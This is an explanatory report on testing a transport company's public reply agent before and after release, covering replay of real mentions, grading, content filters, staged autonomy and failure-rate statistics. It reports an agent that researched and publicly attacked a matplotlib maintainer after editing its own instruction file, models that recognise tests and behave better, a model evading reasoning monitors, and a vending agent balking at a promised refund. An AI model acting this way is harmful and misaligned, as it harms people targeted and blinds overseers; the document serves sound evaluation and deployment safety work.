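In February 2026, an agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had turned down its work. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. The agent's account, crabby-rathbun, had submitted a small change to the project through GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. According to Willison (2026), the change responded to a request for a minor speed improvement that was labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh closed the submission under a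 policy that required human contribution, the Casualty Actuarial Society reports.

The account belonged to MJ Rathbun, an agent running on OpenClaw. It researched Shambaugh, wrote an 1,100-word attack on him, published it on its blog and posted the link under the closed request. In the post, the agent accused him of "gatekeeping" and said he had decided that AI agents "aren't welcome contributors", as quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. This all happened within 59 hours of continuous activity, according to Shambaugh's post on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

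The agent's operator came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, check its own mentions and blog frequently about its work. The operator supervised it with messages of five to ten words, and when it reported a comment, usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and responded to news of the backlash with "you should act more professional". The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

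The agent's personality came from a text file, SOUL.md. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God", and its instructions were to have strong opinions, support free speech, not "stand down" when right, and not be an asshole. Shambaugh found none of the elaborate tricks used to defeat a model's safety training. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when the lines about free speech and standing down had appeared.

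Nobody can verify the operator's story, and the only activity logs available are from GitHub. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. These estimates come from one person, who was the target of the attack, but he also sets out the evidence against the explanation he prefers.

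The case suggests that the transport company's test should include people who refuse, criticise or ignore the agent. The company should also finalise the agent's instructions before testing and prevent the agent from changing them. Poynter lists Grok's instructions on how to respond among the likely causes of its hateful posts in July 2025. The test also has to cover every place the agent can publish. If the operator had required approval only for GitHub comments, the attack would still have appeared on the blog.

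### How often public AI answers are wrong

Grok provides the best evidence on error rates because X users constantly ask it in public whether posts are true. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected about 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity, a rival AI service, between February and September 2025. They compared the bots' ratings of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the humans 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the humans agreed with one another 64.0% of the time.

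*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites newer figures from the same team, based on 188 posts and three hired professional fact-checkers. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

On 13.6% of the posts that both bots rated, one bot rated the claim true and the other rated it false. If those claims were clearly true or false, at least one bot was wrong each time, so the bots' average error rate on the posts they both rated was at least 6.8%. This is a firmer figure than 42%, which shouldn't be read as Grok's error rate because the same reasoning would make the professionals wrong almost as often.

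Wack and Warren studied 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. In a sample of these, when a Perplexity model could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. That is encouraging, although two AI models may make the same mistakes. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and the rest offered no evidence.

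The transport agent has an easier job than Grok because it can answer most passengers' questions from the company's own data. It can also link to the timetable so that passengers and graders can check its answers. But its error rate may rise during disruptions, when passengers most need accurate answers. Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most* judges Grok more right than wrong at scale but strongly advises against relying on it for a single fast-moving story. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes Grok's difficulties during a conflict that produced a lot of fake and recycled footage. A test that covers only two quiet weeks could therefore make the transport agent look safer than it is.

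A model's answers may also differ if a company tests it through one product and publishes through another. Renault and colleagues found that versions of Grok available through its API agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public bot did.

### Replaying real mentions

In a dry run, the agent can answer live mentions as they arrive or replay old ones. OpenAI has used the replay method to forecast how new models will behave in ChatGPT. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out the steps, which the transport company could adapt as follows:

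1. Collect recent mentions at random, each with its thread and the timetable and service data as they stood at the time.
2. Remove the answer that staff gave and everything that came after it.
3. Let the new agent respond, or choose not to, with publishing off.
4. Read the drafts for kinds of error that nobody expected, and add them to the list of harms.
5. Fix the grading rules, then record a predicted rate for each harm.
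6. After launch, grade published replies by the same rules and compare the two rates.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations and predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. When the actual rate of a problem changed by at least that factor between models, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while tests that used deliberately difficult prompts did so in only seven. For problems whose rate barely changed, however, assuming that the old rate would continue often worked better.

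The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, while the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. With an error of that size, the transport company could forecast one harmful reply every two days and get more than ten a day. Most of OpenAI's largest errors happened because the simulated environment differed from the real one. A transport agent would have the same problem if it answered last Tuesday's questions using today's departures, so the company needs to save the original departure data.

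OpenAI does not expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 500 questions a day, the transport company would need 400 days to collect that many. Williams and colleagues also regenerated only one response in each conversation. The matplotlib attack involved research, a blog post and a comment, so replaying a single answer might have missed it. Some of the company's testers should play passengers who argue back, and they should let the agent finish everything it starts.

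### Choosing and grading the drafts

Suppose 140 of the 7,000 mentions in a fortnight are dangerous because they accuse an employee, report an injury or demand money. A random sample of 640 would include only about 13 of them. The company should instead grade the drafts for all 140, plus a random 500 of the other 6,860. It can add old complaints and invented cases if the fortnight included no deaths on the line or rumours about drivers.

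The company must then correct for having picked so many dangerous cases. Suppose the graders find seven harmful drafts among the 140 and two among the 500. The uncorrected rate is nine in 640, or 1.4%. But the 500 are a sample from a group of 6,860, so the two harmful drafts represent about 27 in that group. The estimate for the whole fortnight is therefore 34 harmful drafts in 7,000, or about 0.5%. Invented cases should stay out of this calculation because they have no natural frequency.

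Each draft needs a grade for severity as well as accuracy. A simple scale could be 0 for a good answer, 1 for a clumsy one, 2 for a harmful but correctable one, such as a wrong fare, and 3 for a serious failure. Graders should assume that many people will read the reply, because even an obscure error can spread. Bobek and colleagues (2026), in *Asking Grok*, found that nearly 80% of requests to Grok came inside existing threads, where casual readers are less likely to notice them. But the Columbia Journalism Review describes a false correction to an MSNBC video that people shared as a screenshot before X's volunteers had finished rating it.

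Two people should grade each draft independently, without knowing whether the agent or an employee wrote it. Mixing in employees' answers also shows how often staff make the same mistakes. Wack and Warren had two people sort 100 of Grok's answers into four categories: true, false, mixed and declined. The two agreed on 84%. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, so researchers often report kappa, which is calculated as

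(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chance would have produced agreement on about a third of the answers, so kappa was 0.76. Each person agreed with an AI grader, Claude, on 74% of the answers, for a kappa of about 0.6. Most disagreements were over whether an answer was mixed.

Kappa is especially useful when harm is rare. Suppose two graders each mark 10 of 500 drafts as serious failures, but only five of those drafts are the same. They agree on 98% of the drafts, yet kappa is only 0.49, because two people who mark nearly everything as harmless will agree on most drafts by chance. The company should then clarify its rules and have the drafts graded again. Until it settles a disagreement, it should count a draft as a serious failure if either grader did.

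### When the agent should stay silent

Wack and Warren used Claude to classify the requests to Grok, and it labeled 24.4% of them as rhetorical or containing no question. Some users tag Grok only to mock the person who wrote the post. Yet Grok declined to give a verdict on just 2.1% of the posts for which the researchers recovered an answer. This doesn't prove that Grok should have declined more often, but a company account that declined as rarely would take part in other people's quarrels.

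To test for this, staff should decide what the agent should do with each mention before they see its draft. Suppose they choose 500 mentions and decide that the agent should answer 400, pass 60 to an employee and ignore 40. The agent answers 390 of the 400, but also 45 of the 60 and 20 of the 40. It has made the right choice for 85% of the mentions, but it has answered 65 of the 100 that it should not have answered.

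The log should record each decision not to answer, because a missing draft may mean that the software crashed. Wack and Warren had a similar problem, since they could not be sure that Grok had not answered when a reply was missing from their data.

### What a content filter catches

An automatic filter can hold suspicious drafts for staff to review, but it makes mistakes. Its false negative rate is the share of harmful drafts it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless drafts it holds. Suppose the transport agent writes 500 drafts a day, five of them harmful, and staff take two minutes to review each held draft.

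| Filter setting | False negative rate | False positive rate | Harmful replies published | Harmless drafts held per day | Daily review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20% | 4% | 1 a day | About 20 | 48 minutes |
| Strict | 5% | 20% | 1 every four days | 99 | Nearly 3½ hours |

The lenient filter holds about 24 drafts a day, of which only four are harmful, so staff may start approving drafts out of habit. The strict filter lets fewer harmful replies through but delays a fifth of the good ones.

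These averages can also hide a type of harm that the filter never catches. Suppose four of the five harmful drafts contain insults and the fifth politely apologises for a driver who was drunk. A filter that detects only abusive language could catch all four insults and miss the apology every time, with the same 20% false negative rate overall. The passages of the matplotlib attack that 404 Media quotes contain no swearing or threats. A filter that reads only the draft also can't check whether the 8.15 is running.

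Narrower checks can cover some of these gaps. Software can compare any departure time in a draft with the service data, and hold every draft that names or describes an employee or offers money. The company should measure each check's false negative rate on harmful drafts of every type that it writes itself, because the agent's own drafts may contain too few. It can measure the false positive rate on ordinary drafts from the dry run.

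### Whether the dry run predicts live behaviour

An agent may behave better in a test because its model recognises that it is being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model showed this awareness about 13% of the time and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this awareness, the model misbehaved more in some cases, but it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

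More recent models seem more likely to notice that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz, who quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, so he reads unchanged scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. OpenAI warned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

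Replaying real messages helps because they contain fewer clues that the agent is being tested. OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real use or evaluations. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with almost all of the traditional tests. GPT-5.2 is an older model, so the company releasing the agent would need to repeat this comparison with the model it plans to use. Even then, the comparison could miss a model that detects a test but labels it as real use.

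The company can remove some clues that the agent is in a dry run. If the agent tries to post with a read-only credential, the resulting error could reveal the test. A separate publishing process can instead save the draft and return the usual confirmation, although an agent that rereads the thread will find its reply missing. Once staff start publishing approved replies, the company should check whether the agent's drafts get worse.

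A dry run also can't show how people would react to the replies, because studying those reactions requires publishing them. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026), for example, compares 50 corrections that used Grok with 50 that people wrote themselves, and includes only corrections that received at least one reply. A survey is a partial substitute. Renault and colleagues showed AI fact-checks to 1,592 Americans and found that the checks made their beliefs more accurate, but reactions to Grok split along party lines when participants knew which model had written the check. The transport company could show drafts to a panel of passengers, with and without a label saying that an AI wrote them. The panel might find an answer cold or confusing, but its reactions wouldn't show how a hostile crowd would respond.

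### A pass condition for each type of harm

A single average score would let good answers about fares make up for an accusation against a driver. The company should therefore set a separate condition for each type of harm.

| Harm | Cases to include | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | Ordinary questions and a day of severe disruption | No error that could strand or endanger a passenger, and no more lesser errors than staff make on the same questions |
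| Defamation | Complaints that name an employee or make one easy to identify | No draft states, repeats or apologises for an unproven accusation |
| Harassment | Refusals, insults and long arguments | No draft insults anyone, attacks their motives or pursues them elsewhere |
| Impersonation | Questions about whether the agent is human, and requests for a manager's comments | No draft claims to come from a person or invents a quotation |
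| Unauthorised promises | Requests for refunds, compensation and exceptions | Every promise follows written policy and reaches the staff who must keep it |
| Replies where silence was right | Jokes, mockery, deaths and quarrels between strangers | No reply in the sensitive cases and replies to at most 5% of the others, while still answering at least 95% of the questions it should |

The condition on invented quotations reflects what happened after the matplotlib attack, when the news site Ars Technica had to withdraw an article on the attack that contained AI-fabricated quotes. The article attributed statements to Shambaugh that he hadn't made, after he had already been the subject of one false account.

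A promise can comply with policy and still not be kept. *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6* describes a simulated vending business in which Claude promised a customer a refund, then debated whether to pay the $3.50 because "every dollar counts". Testers should check that each promised refund reaches a test version of the payment system. If the agent promises 20 passengers refunds they are owed but only 18 requests reach the staff who pay them, the agent has failed the test, even though all 20 replies were correct when it wrote them.

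## How many clean replies justify the next stage

If the transport agent finishes its dry run without a serious failure, the company still has to decide how much the agent may publish and whether someone must read each reply first. Even after a thousand clean drafts, an agent posting 500 replies a day could still have a serious failure every day.

### A ladder of six stages

The company could enable the agent's powers in this order, moving up only when it has the evidence for the next stage.

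| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Limit on exposure | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | A trial post failed through every route the agent could use | The agent writes nothing | The employee who runs the account |
| Dry run | The agent finds the right thread and the right departure data | Only graders see the drafts | The head of customer service |
| Approval of every reply | The agent passed the security test, and its drafts met the condition for each type of harm | As many replies as staff can read properly | The head of customer service, unless the security team objects |
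| Capped replies to people who mention the account | Enough clean drafts to support the cap | A daily cap, with approval still required for accusations, injuries and money | A senior manager who did not build the agent |
| Original posts | A separate record of clean draft posts | Notices of delays and closures, a few a day | The same manager and the head of service information |
| Unsolicited replies, if ever | The platform's permission and a separate record | Zero for the transport company | The platform as well as the company |

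A good record with one type of action is little evidence that an agent can handle another. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), an agent's authority widens one step at a time within a single class of action, and evidence from one class does not count toward another. For example, thousands of good answers about fares would not show that the agent can write a closure notice.

Notices come late in this sequence because every follower may see them and because approving them takes little time. At five notices a day and two minutes each, approval takes ten minutes a day, so the company may never need to automate it. A company might still reasonably enable notices before replies, since strangers have less influence over them.

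Some actions should require approval no matter how good the agent's record is. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) describes a gate that sorts an agent's actions into 33 classes and lets the agent earn permission to perform some of them unattended. Thirteen classes never qualify, because mistakes in them would be too severe. Taneja and Weber work for Pheo, which makes the gate. The transport company should also always require approval for replies to accusations against staff and for unsolicited replies, which X's rules don't let it send to people who merely complain about its buses.

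### How published frameworks handle promotion

The five readiness levels in *CAGE-1* roughly match this ladder. A level 0 agent stays in a sandbox, and a level 1 agent retrieves and summarises approved information. At level 2 it prepares actions for a person to approve. It carries out limited actions at level 3 and whole approved workflows at level 4, under continuous monitoring. *CAGE-1* advises most companies to start at level 1 or 2 and to run a formal evaluation before any high-risk deployment at level 3 or 4.

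That evaluation scores twelve areas, such as authority, tool safety and behaviour when something fails, from 0 for "uncontrolled" to 4 for "assured". High-risk areas need at least a 3, which means software enforces the control while the agent runs. The company then writes a deployment decision record stating whether it has approved, restricted or rejected the agent. The record is a good way to make someone accountable for promoting the agent to the next stage, but the scores rate controls rather than results, so an agent with excellent controls could still defame a driver every month.

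*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) organises its checklist by time. Before deployment, a company should record everything the agent does, identify its likely failures, set acceptance criteria, test the whole system in a realistic environment and prepare a way to reverse the launch. During early deployment, it should monitor the agent's steps and collect user reports. Later, it should feed what it has learned back into the agent and report how thorough its testing was.

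The checklist calls for acceptance criteria based on many runs, because an agent may answer the same question differently each time, but the company sets the numbers. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that there is no widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs, and that developers use project-specific thresholds.

Under the validated deployment principle agreed in Singapore in 2026, whoever deploys an agent should likewise decide what would justify expanding or restricting its autonomy. The principle covers updates and withdrawal as well as the first release, so it suits a staged release in which an agent can also return to an earlier stage. It doesn't set a failure rate either, and a single rate would make little sense for both a reply bot and an agent that summarises meetings.

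*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) goes further towards a numerical rule. Its agents progress from observing to drafting in a sandbox, then drafting for approval, then working independently, with a separate record for each skill. Promotion depends partly on the correction rate, which is the share of outputs in a block of consecutive work that a person had to correct. The blocks don't overlap, so the same work can't count twice, and a person must authorise each promotion even if the figures are good. The correction rate has a serious weakness for public replies because it counts a misspelt station name and a false accusation as one correction each.

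Some working systems are still at the approval stage. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes software for running scientific computing jobs. Its agent can read data and edit files in the user's own folders without asking, but it needs approval for every job submission. The developers want evidence that the agent can reliably resubmit repaired jobs without human correction before they let it do so unattended.

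### The rule of three

To turn a clean record into a limit on the failure rate, suppose every reply has the same probability *p* of being a serious failure, and that one reply's failure doesn't affect the chance of another's. The probability that *n* replies are all clean is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a long clean run unlikely, so the company can look for the rate at which that run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

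(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 in the 95% upper bound, 3/*n*, comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial*, gives this derivation and suggests using the shortcut only for samples of about 100 or more. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but *n* clean replies can't rule out any rate below the bound with 95% confidence.

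Drug safety specialists use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* stresses that not seeing a side effect in a trial doesn't show that the drug can't cause it.

After 1,000 clean replies, the company can be 95% confident that the agent's rate of serious failures is at most 3/1,000, or 0.3%. At 500 replies a day, the agent could still average up to 1.5 serious failures a day. The agent writes 15,000 replies in 30 days, so if the company will tolerate at most one serious failure a month, the rate must be no higher than 1 in 15,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 45,000 clean replies, or 90 days.

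| Clean replies | 95% upper bound | Serious failures it allows at 500 replies a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | About 130 a day |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.5 a day |
| 7,000 | 0.043% | One every 4 to 5 days |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | One every 10 days |
| 45,000 | 0.0067% | One every 30 days |

The first row uses the exact formula and comes from Taneja and Weber. They criticise the common practice of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals, and calculate that operators would need three to fifteen times as much evidence to meet their own stated tolerance for risk.

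The 90 days don't depend on how busy the account is. If the agent wrote only 50 replies a day, one failure a month would be 1 in 1,500 replies, and the 4,500 clean replies required would still take 90 days to collect. At a constant volume, the clean period must be three times the tolerated gap between failures, so demonstrating a limit of one failure a year would take three years.

*Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* gives 4.74 in place of the 3 after one failure, and 6.30 after two. One failure in 45,000 replies therefore raises the bound to 4.74/45,000, or about 1.6 failures a month. Meeting the original limit would then take 71,100 replies in total, or 142 days, with no second failure.

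The company should find out why the agent falsely accused a driver, rather than simply wait out the extra 52 days. Until staff find the cause, the agent may repeat the accusation the next time a passenger uses similar words. Fixing the cause changes the agent, so the company then needs to collect new evidence on the changed version.

Even a good agent can fail this test through bad luck. An agent that makes a serious mistake once in 150,000 replies has a tenth of the error rate the limit allows, but only a 74% chance of completing 45,000 replies without one. The company could reasonably decide that the limit is too strict if its own staff make serious mistakes more than once a month. It should make that comparison before the count begins, because afterwards it will be tempting to choose a limit the agent has already met.

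### Setting the daily cap

Few companies will wait 90 days before letting an agent publish anything on its own. But if a company starts with live replies, capped at 25 a day to protect the public, and counts only those, it needs 1,800 days to reach 45,000.

The company can avoid this by counting drafts as well. Staff read all 500 of the day's answers, including those the agent is not yet allowed to publish, and raise the cap as the clean record grows. For a limit of one serious failure every 30 days, the calculation is:

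daily cap × 30 × 3/*n* ≤ 1, so daily cap ≤ *n*/90

After 1,000 clean drafts, the agent could publish 11 replies a day on its own. A two-week dry run with 7,000 clean drafts would allow 77 a day, and 45,000 clean drafts would allow all 500. The bound stays at one public failure a month at each step, so the company gets some benefit early without accepting more risk. If the company also requires approval for replies involving accusations, injuries or demands for money, the real risk should be lower.

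A draft counts as clean only if someone has read it. If graders read 500 of the 7,000 drafts and find nothing wrong, *n* is 500 and the cap is five replies a day. A lack of complaints doesn't show that a reply is clean, since the driver it accused may not have seen it.

Replaying old mentions from the company's archive avoids the wait for new ones, but someone still has to read the drafts. Software could produce 45,000 drafts quickly, while grading them at two minutes each would take 1,500 hours.

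Concentrating on dangerous mentions reduces the grading needed. About ten mentions a day, or 300 a month, accuse an employee, report an injury or demand money. If all serious failures came from these, a limit of one failure a month would be a rate of 1 in 300, and the company would need only 900 clean answers to such mentions. Grading them would take 30 hours. However, an ordinary question about the last train can also produce a serious failure, so the company still needs evidence from the other 490 daily mentions. It can collect that more slowly while the cap is low.

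### What approval costs, and what tired reviewers miss

Reading 500 replies a day at 30 seconds each takes over four hours. Thirty seconds is enough to check a fare but not to investigate an accusation or look up the conditions for a refund. At two minutes each, the same work needs more than two full-time employees. The approval stage can therefore only be temporary, because the company will eventually either stop paying for it or start rushing it.

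People who approve hundreds of good drafts may stop checking for bad ones. According to Axios, the same concern led Meta to let Muse proceed without asking on lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. Taneja and Weber expect a worse outcome, that constantly interrupted operators will switch the control off and end up less protected than if they had never installed it.

Both companies want to sell agents or controls that interrupt people less, and neither supports its claim by measuring how often reviewers miss a bad draft. The concern is still plausible enough for the transport company to test its own reviewers. It can mix real drafts with ones that have known faults, such as a polite apology for a named driver's unproven drunkenness, and record how many of the faulty drafts reviewers catch. The publishing gate must block these planted drafts even if a reviewer approves them.

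The company needs more clean replies if reviewers miss some serious failures. If reviewers catch 80% of them, a record of *n* replies with no detected failures gives an upper bound of 3/(0.8*n*) on the serious failure rate. The company then needs 56,250 apparently clean replies instead of 45,000, which takes about 113 days. If reviewers catch only half, it needs 180 days. The rule of three applies to the reviewers too, so a team that catches all 30 planted drafts may still miss nearly 10% of real serious failures.

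Staff should also count serious failures that they correct before publication. Otherwise the company will promote the agent for work its staff did.

The company can reduce fatigue by dividing the work. One group could spend two minutes on each of the ten dangerous mentions, or 20 minutes a day. If software has checked the departure times in the ordinary answers, reviewers can concentrate on the rest. Reviewers could also work shorter shifts, and the company could watch for a sudden drop in the time they spend on each draft.

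### Replies that fail together

The calculation so far assumes that replies are independent, but the transport agent's replies all depend on the same timetable, model and instructions. If someone uploads the wrong Sunday timetable, the agent may give 200 passengers the same wrong answer, even though it would have answered them all correctly before the upload.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which develops tests for systems built from several agents, considers an extreme case in which every task has the same average chance of success but all the outcomes depend completely on one another. Such an agent might answer everything correctly on 99 days out of 100 and everything wrongly on the other day. Five hundred clean replies on one day would then provide only one piece of evidence.

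Disruptions are the most likely source of shared errors, so the company should count them separately. Suppose the 90 days include 60 disruptions and the agent handles all of them well. The upper bound is 3/60, so the agent could still mishandle one disruption in 20, or one a month. Each mishandled disruption might produce dozens of false replies before anyone notices. The company could not rule this out from the 45,000 clean replies, because most of them answered questions on ordinary days.

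A long record from one season also doesn't show how an agent handles events that didn't happen in that season. An agent tested from March to May has not dealt with snow or the Christmas timetable. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies statistical limits on the risk from agents, warns that such limits depend on assumptions that audits don't test, including that results carry over to new conditions. The transport company can replay last winter's mentions with service data from the same period, and lower the cap when the agent faces new conditions.

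The company can also limit the damage from an error repeated across replies. If the agent can give only 20 answers about one disruption before an employee checks a few of them, a wrong timetable misleads 20 passengers instead of 200.

### Checking the count every morning

The rule of three also assumes that the company chose the length of the test in advance. Most companies would watch the results as they came in, and *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* describes a team that launches once the figures on its dashboard look good enough. A limit calculated for a fixed number of replies doesn't apply if the team stops testing because the results look good.

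Checking the count during the test does no harm if the agent can pass only by completing its first 45,000 replies without a failure, but giving it more chances to pass makes a wrong pass more likely. Suppose the agent passes if it has no failures in the first 45,000 replies, at most one in the first 71,100, or at most two in the first 94,500. Each condition alone would wrongly pass an agent that fails once a month about 5% of the time. Letting the agent pass by meeting any of the three would raise that to 9.4%.

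If the count restarts from zero after each failure, even an unreliable agent is almost certain to pass given enough attempts. An agent that fails once a month on average may have only a 5% chance of passing any one attempt, but it then has a 40% chance of passing at least one in ten. The company should therefore limit the number of attempts or require a longer clean run after each failure, even if it believes it fixed something each time.

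A sequential test allows for this by remaining valid however often someone looks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which concerns research into how AI models work internally, gives a simple version. It divides the permitted 5% risk of error among all possible looks, with a smaller share for each later one. The measured rate after *n* results then has a margin of error of

√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2*n*), where δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²*n*²)

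After 45,000 clean replies, this margin is 1.7 percentage points, which would allow more than eight serious failures a day. The formula is valid for any proportion, but it gives far too wide a margin when failures are rare.

A test based on betting, which *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* applies to agents, is more useful here. The transport company could start with an imaginary stake of 1 and bet that the agent fails less often than the limit of 1 in 15,000 replies. Each clean reply increases the stake slightly, and each failure cuts it sharply. If the agent is no better than the limit, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the company can check it every morning and promote the agent once the stake reaches 20.

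Suppose the company bets on a failure rate of 1 in 150,000. Each clean reply multiplies the stake by about 1.00006, and each failure divides it by ten. With no failures, the stake reaches 20 after about 50,000 replies, or 100 days. Each failure adds about 38,000 replies, or 77 days. Even with no failures, this test takes an extra ten days, but the company can check the results as often as it likes without invalidating them. The 5% guarantee still assumes that, for an agent that should not pass, the chance of failure is at least the limit on every reply, whatever happened before. An agent that fails only when someone uploads a bad timetable is below the limit on ordinary days, so it could pass before the first bad upload.

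Once the stake has reached 20, later failures don't cancel the pass. That makes sense statistically, because the test is whether the stake ever got that high. But an operator needs a separate rule for demoting an agent that gets worse.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses a sequential test to estimate how likely the next message is to produce a failure that testers haven't seen. Testing stops once the upper bound on that probability falls below a chosen threshold. This suits a company that already sends known problems, such as complaints about named drivers, to staff and mainly wants to know what it has overlooked. In the simplest version, the messages must be independent and come from the same population.

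### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A company that can't wait for 45,000 replies might try to learn more from each mention it has. The agent may answer a complaint safely once but accuse the driver in one of every 200 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this variation to predict failures that a small test would miss:

1. Collect a sample of queries and have the model answer each one many times.
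2. For each query, calculate the share of answers that fail. This is its elicitation probability, *p*.
3. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and convert each *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*).
4. Plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare such dangerous queries are, and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

In a sample of 900, the most dangerous query is roughly a 1-in-900 case. Extending the line gives an estimate of how dangerous a 1-in-90,000 query would be. When Jones and colleagues made that prediction for requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

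Their forecasts were less accurate at predicting whether any answer in a large batch would fail, which is closer to the transport company's question. Forecasts based on 1,000 queries were typically off by a factor of about 20. If the company predicted one serious failure every 20 months, it might get one every month.

The method also requires grading 90,000 drafts if the company samples 100 answers to each of 900 mentions. It would need an automatic grader, whose errors would affect the forecast. If too few mentions ever produced a failure, the company could not extrapolate reliably. Jones and colleagues had this problem with some substances and raised the number of answers to 500 per query. They also assumed that queries after release would resemble those in the test, and did not study people who adapt their messages to the model, as someone baiting a public account would.

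Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of answers needed to estimate how often a model responds harmfully. They alter a copy of the model to make harmful answers more common, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a closed model usually doesn't have.

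One clean answer to a difficult complaint is weak evidence that the agent is safe. In one test, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B model answered 313 harmful requests once each and gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. Even innocent rewording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so the transport company should test many versions of the same complaint.

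*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* reports a larger saving with a small model, Qwen 3 4B, by extrapolating from versions of the model that misbehave more often. A commenter on the post points out that if the altered model prefers a different insult from the original, the extrapolation could greatly underestimate how often the original insults people.

For now, the transport company would do better to use these methods to find dangerous mentions than as a substitute for clean replies. A forecast that may be wrong by a factor of 20 is a poor reason to raise the cap. But if repeated sampling shows that the agent accuses a driver in one of every 200 answers to a certain kind of complaint, staff can take over those complaints immediately.

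### Changes that send the agent back

A clean record applies only to the agent that produced it, with the same model, instructions, tools and data. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for managing AI agents that write software, grants autonomy separately for each type of task. It automatically demotes an agent if a measure passes its limit in repeated tests or live results, for example after a model upgrade.

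The transport company needs similar rules, and it should write them before an update is waiting.

| Change | Stage the agent returns to | What the company must repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new model or model version | Dry run | The security test and the tests for every type of harm |
| New instructions on tone, refusals or complaints | Dry run | The tests for every type of harm, and attacks aimed at the new instructions |
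| A corrected phone number or opening time | No change if the replayed answers differ only in that detail | A short replay of related questions |
| A new tool, memory or source of private data | Read only | Tests of access and permissions, then the full security test |
| A weaker content filter or a change to the publishing gate | Approval of every reply | Tests with harmful drafts, and an attempt to publish with the switch off |
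| A new language or subject | Approval for that language or subject only | A separate count of clean replies |
| The regular timetable update | No change | An automatic check that the data are complete and current |

Small edits to an agent's instructions deserve more caution than their length suggests. The personality file of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh included an instruction not to "stand down" when it was right, which an operator might have considered a matter of style.

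If the count of clean replies restarts with every new model, a company that adopts each version immediately may never finish it. Only 71 days separated Anthropic's test results for Claude Fable 5.1 from a review of its successor's system card, which is too short for a 90-day test. The company can keep using an older version for as long as the supplier offers it, but it then misses any improvements in resistance to attack.

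Replaying archived mentions can shorten the return to a higher stage. The company has the old and new versions answer the same 7,000 mentions, and staff read only the new drafts whose meaning has changed. Reading 700 such drafts at two minutes each would take about 23 hours. If none has a new serious failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/7,000 on the rate of new failures. The daily cap would therefore drop from 500 to 77, then rise again as staff read more of the new version's answers.

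A supplier can change a model it hosts without announcing it. The company should request a fixed version where the supplier offers one, and have the agent answer the same 100 test questions every night. If the answers change unexpectedly, the company should return the agent to approval until someone finds the reason, even if none of the new answers is wrong.

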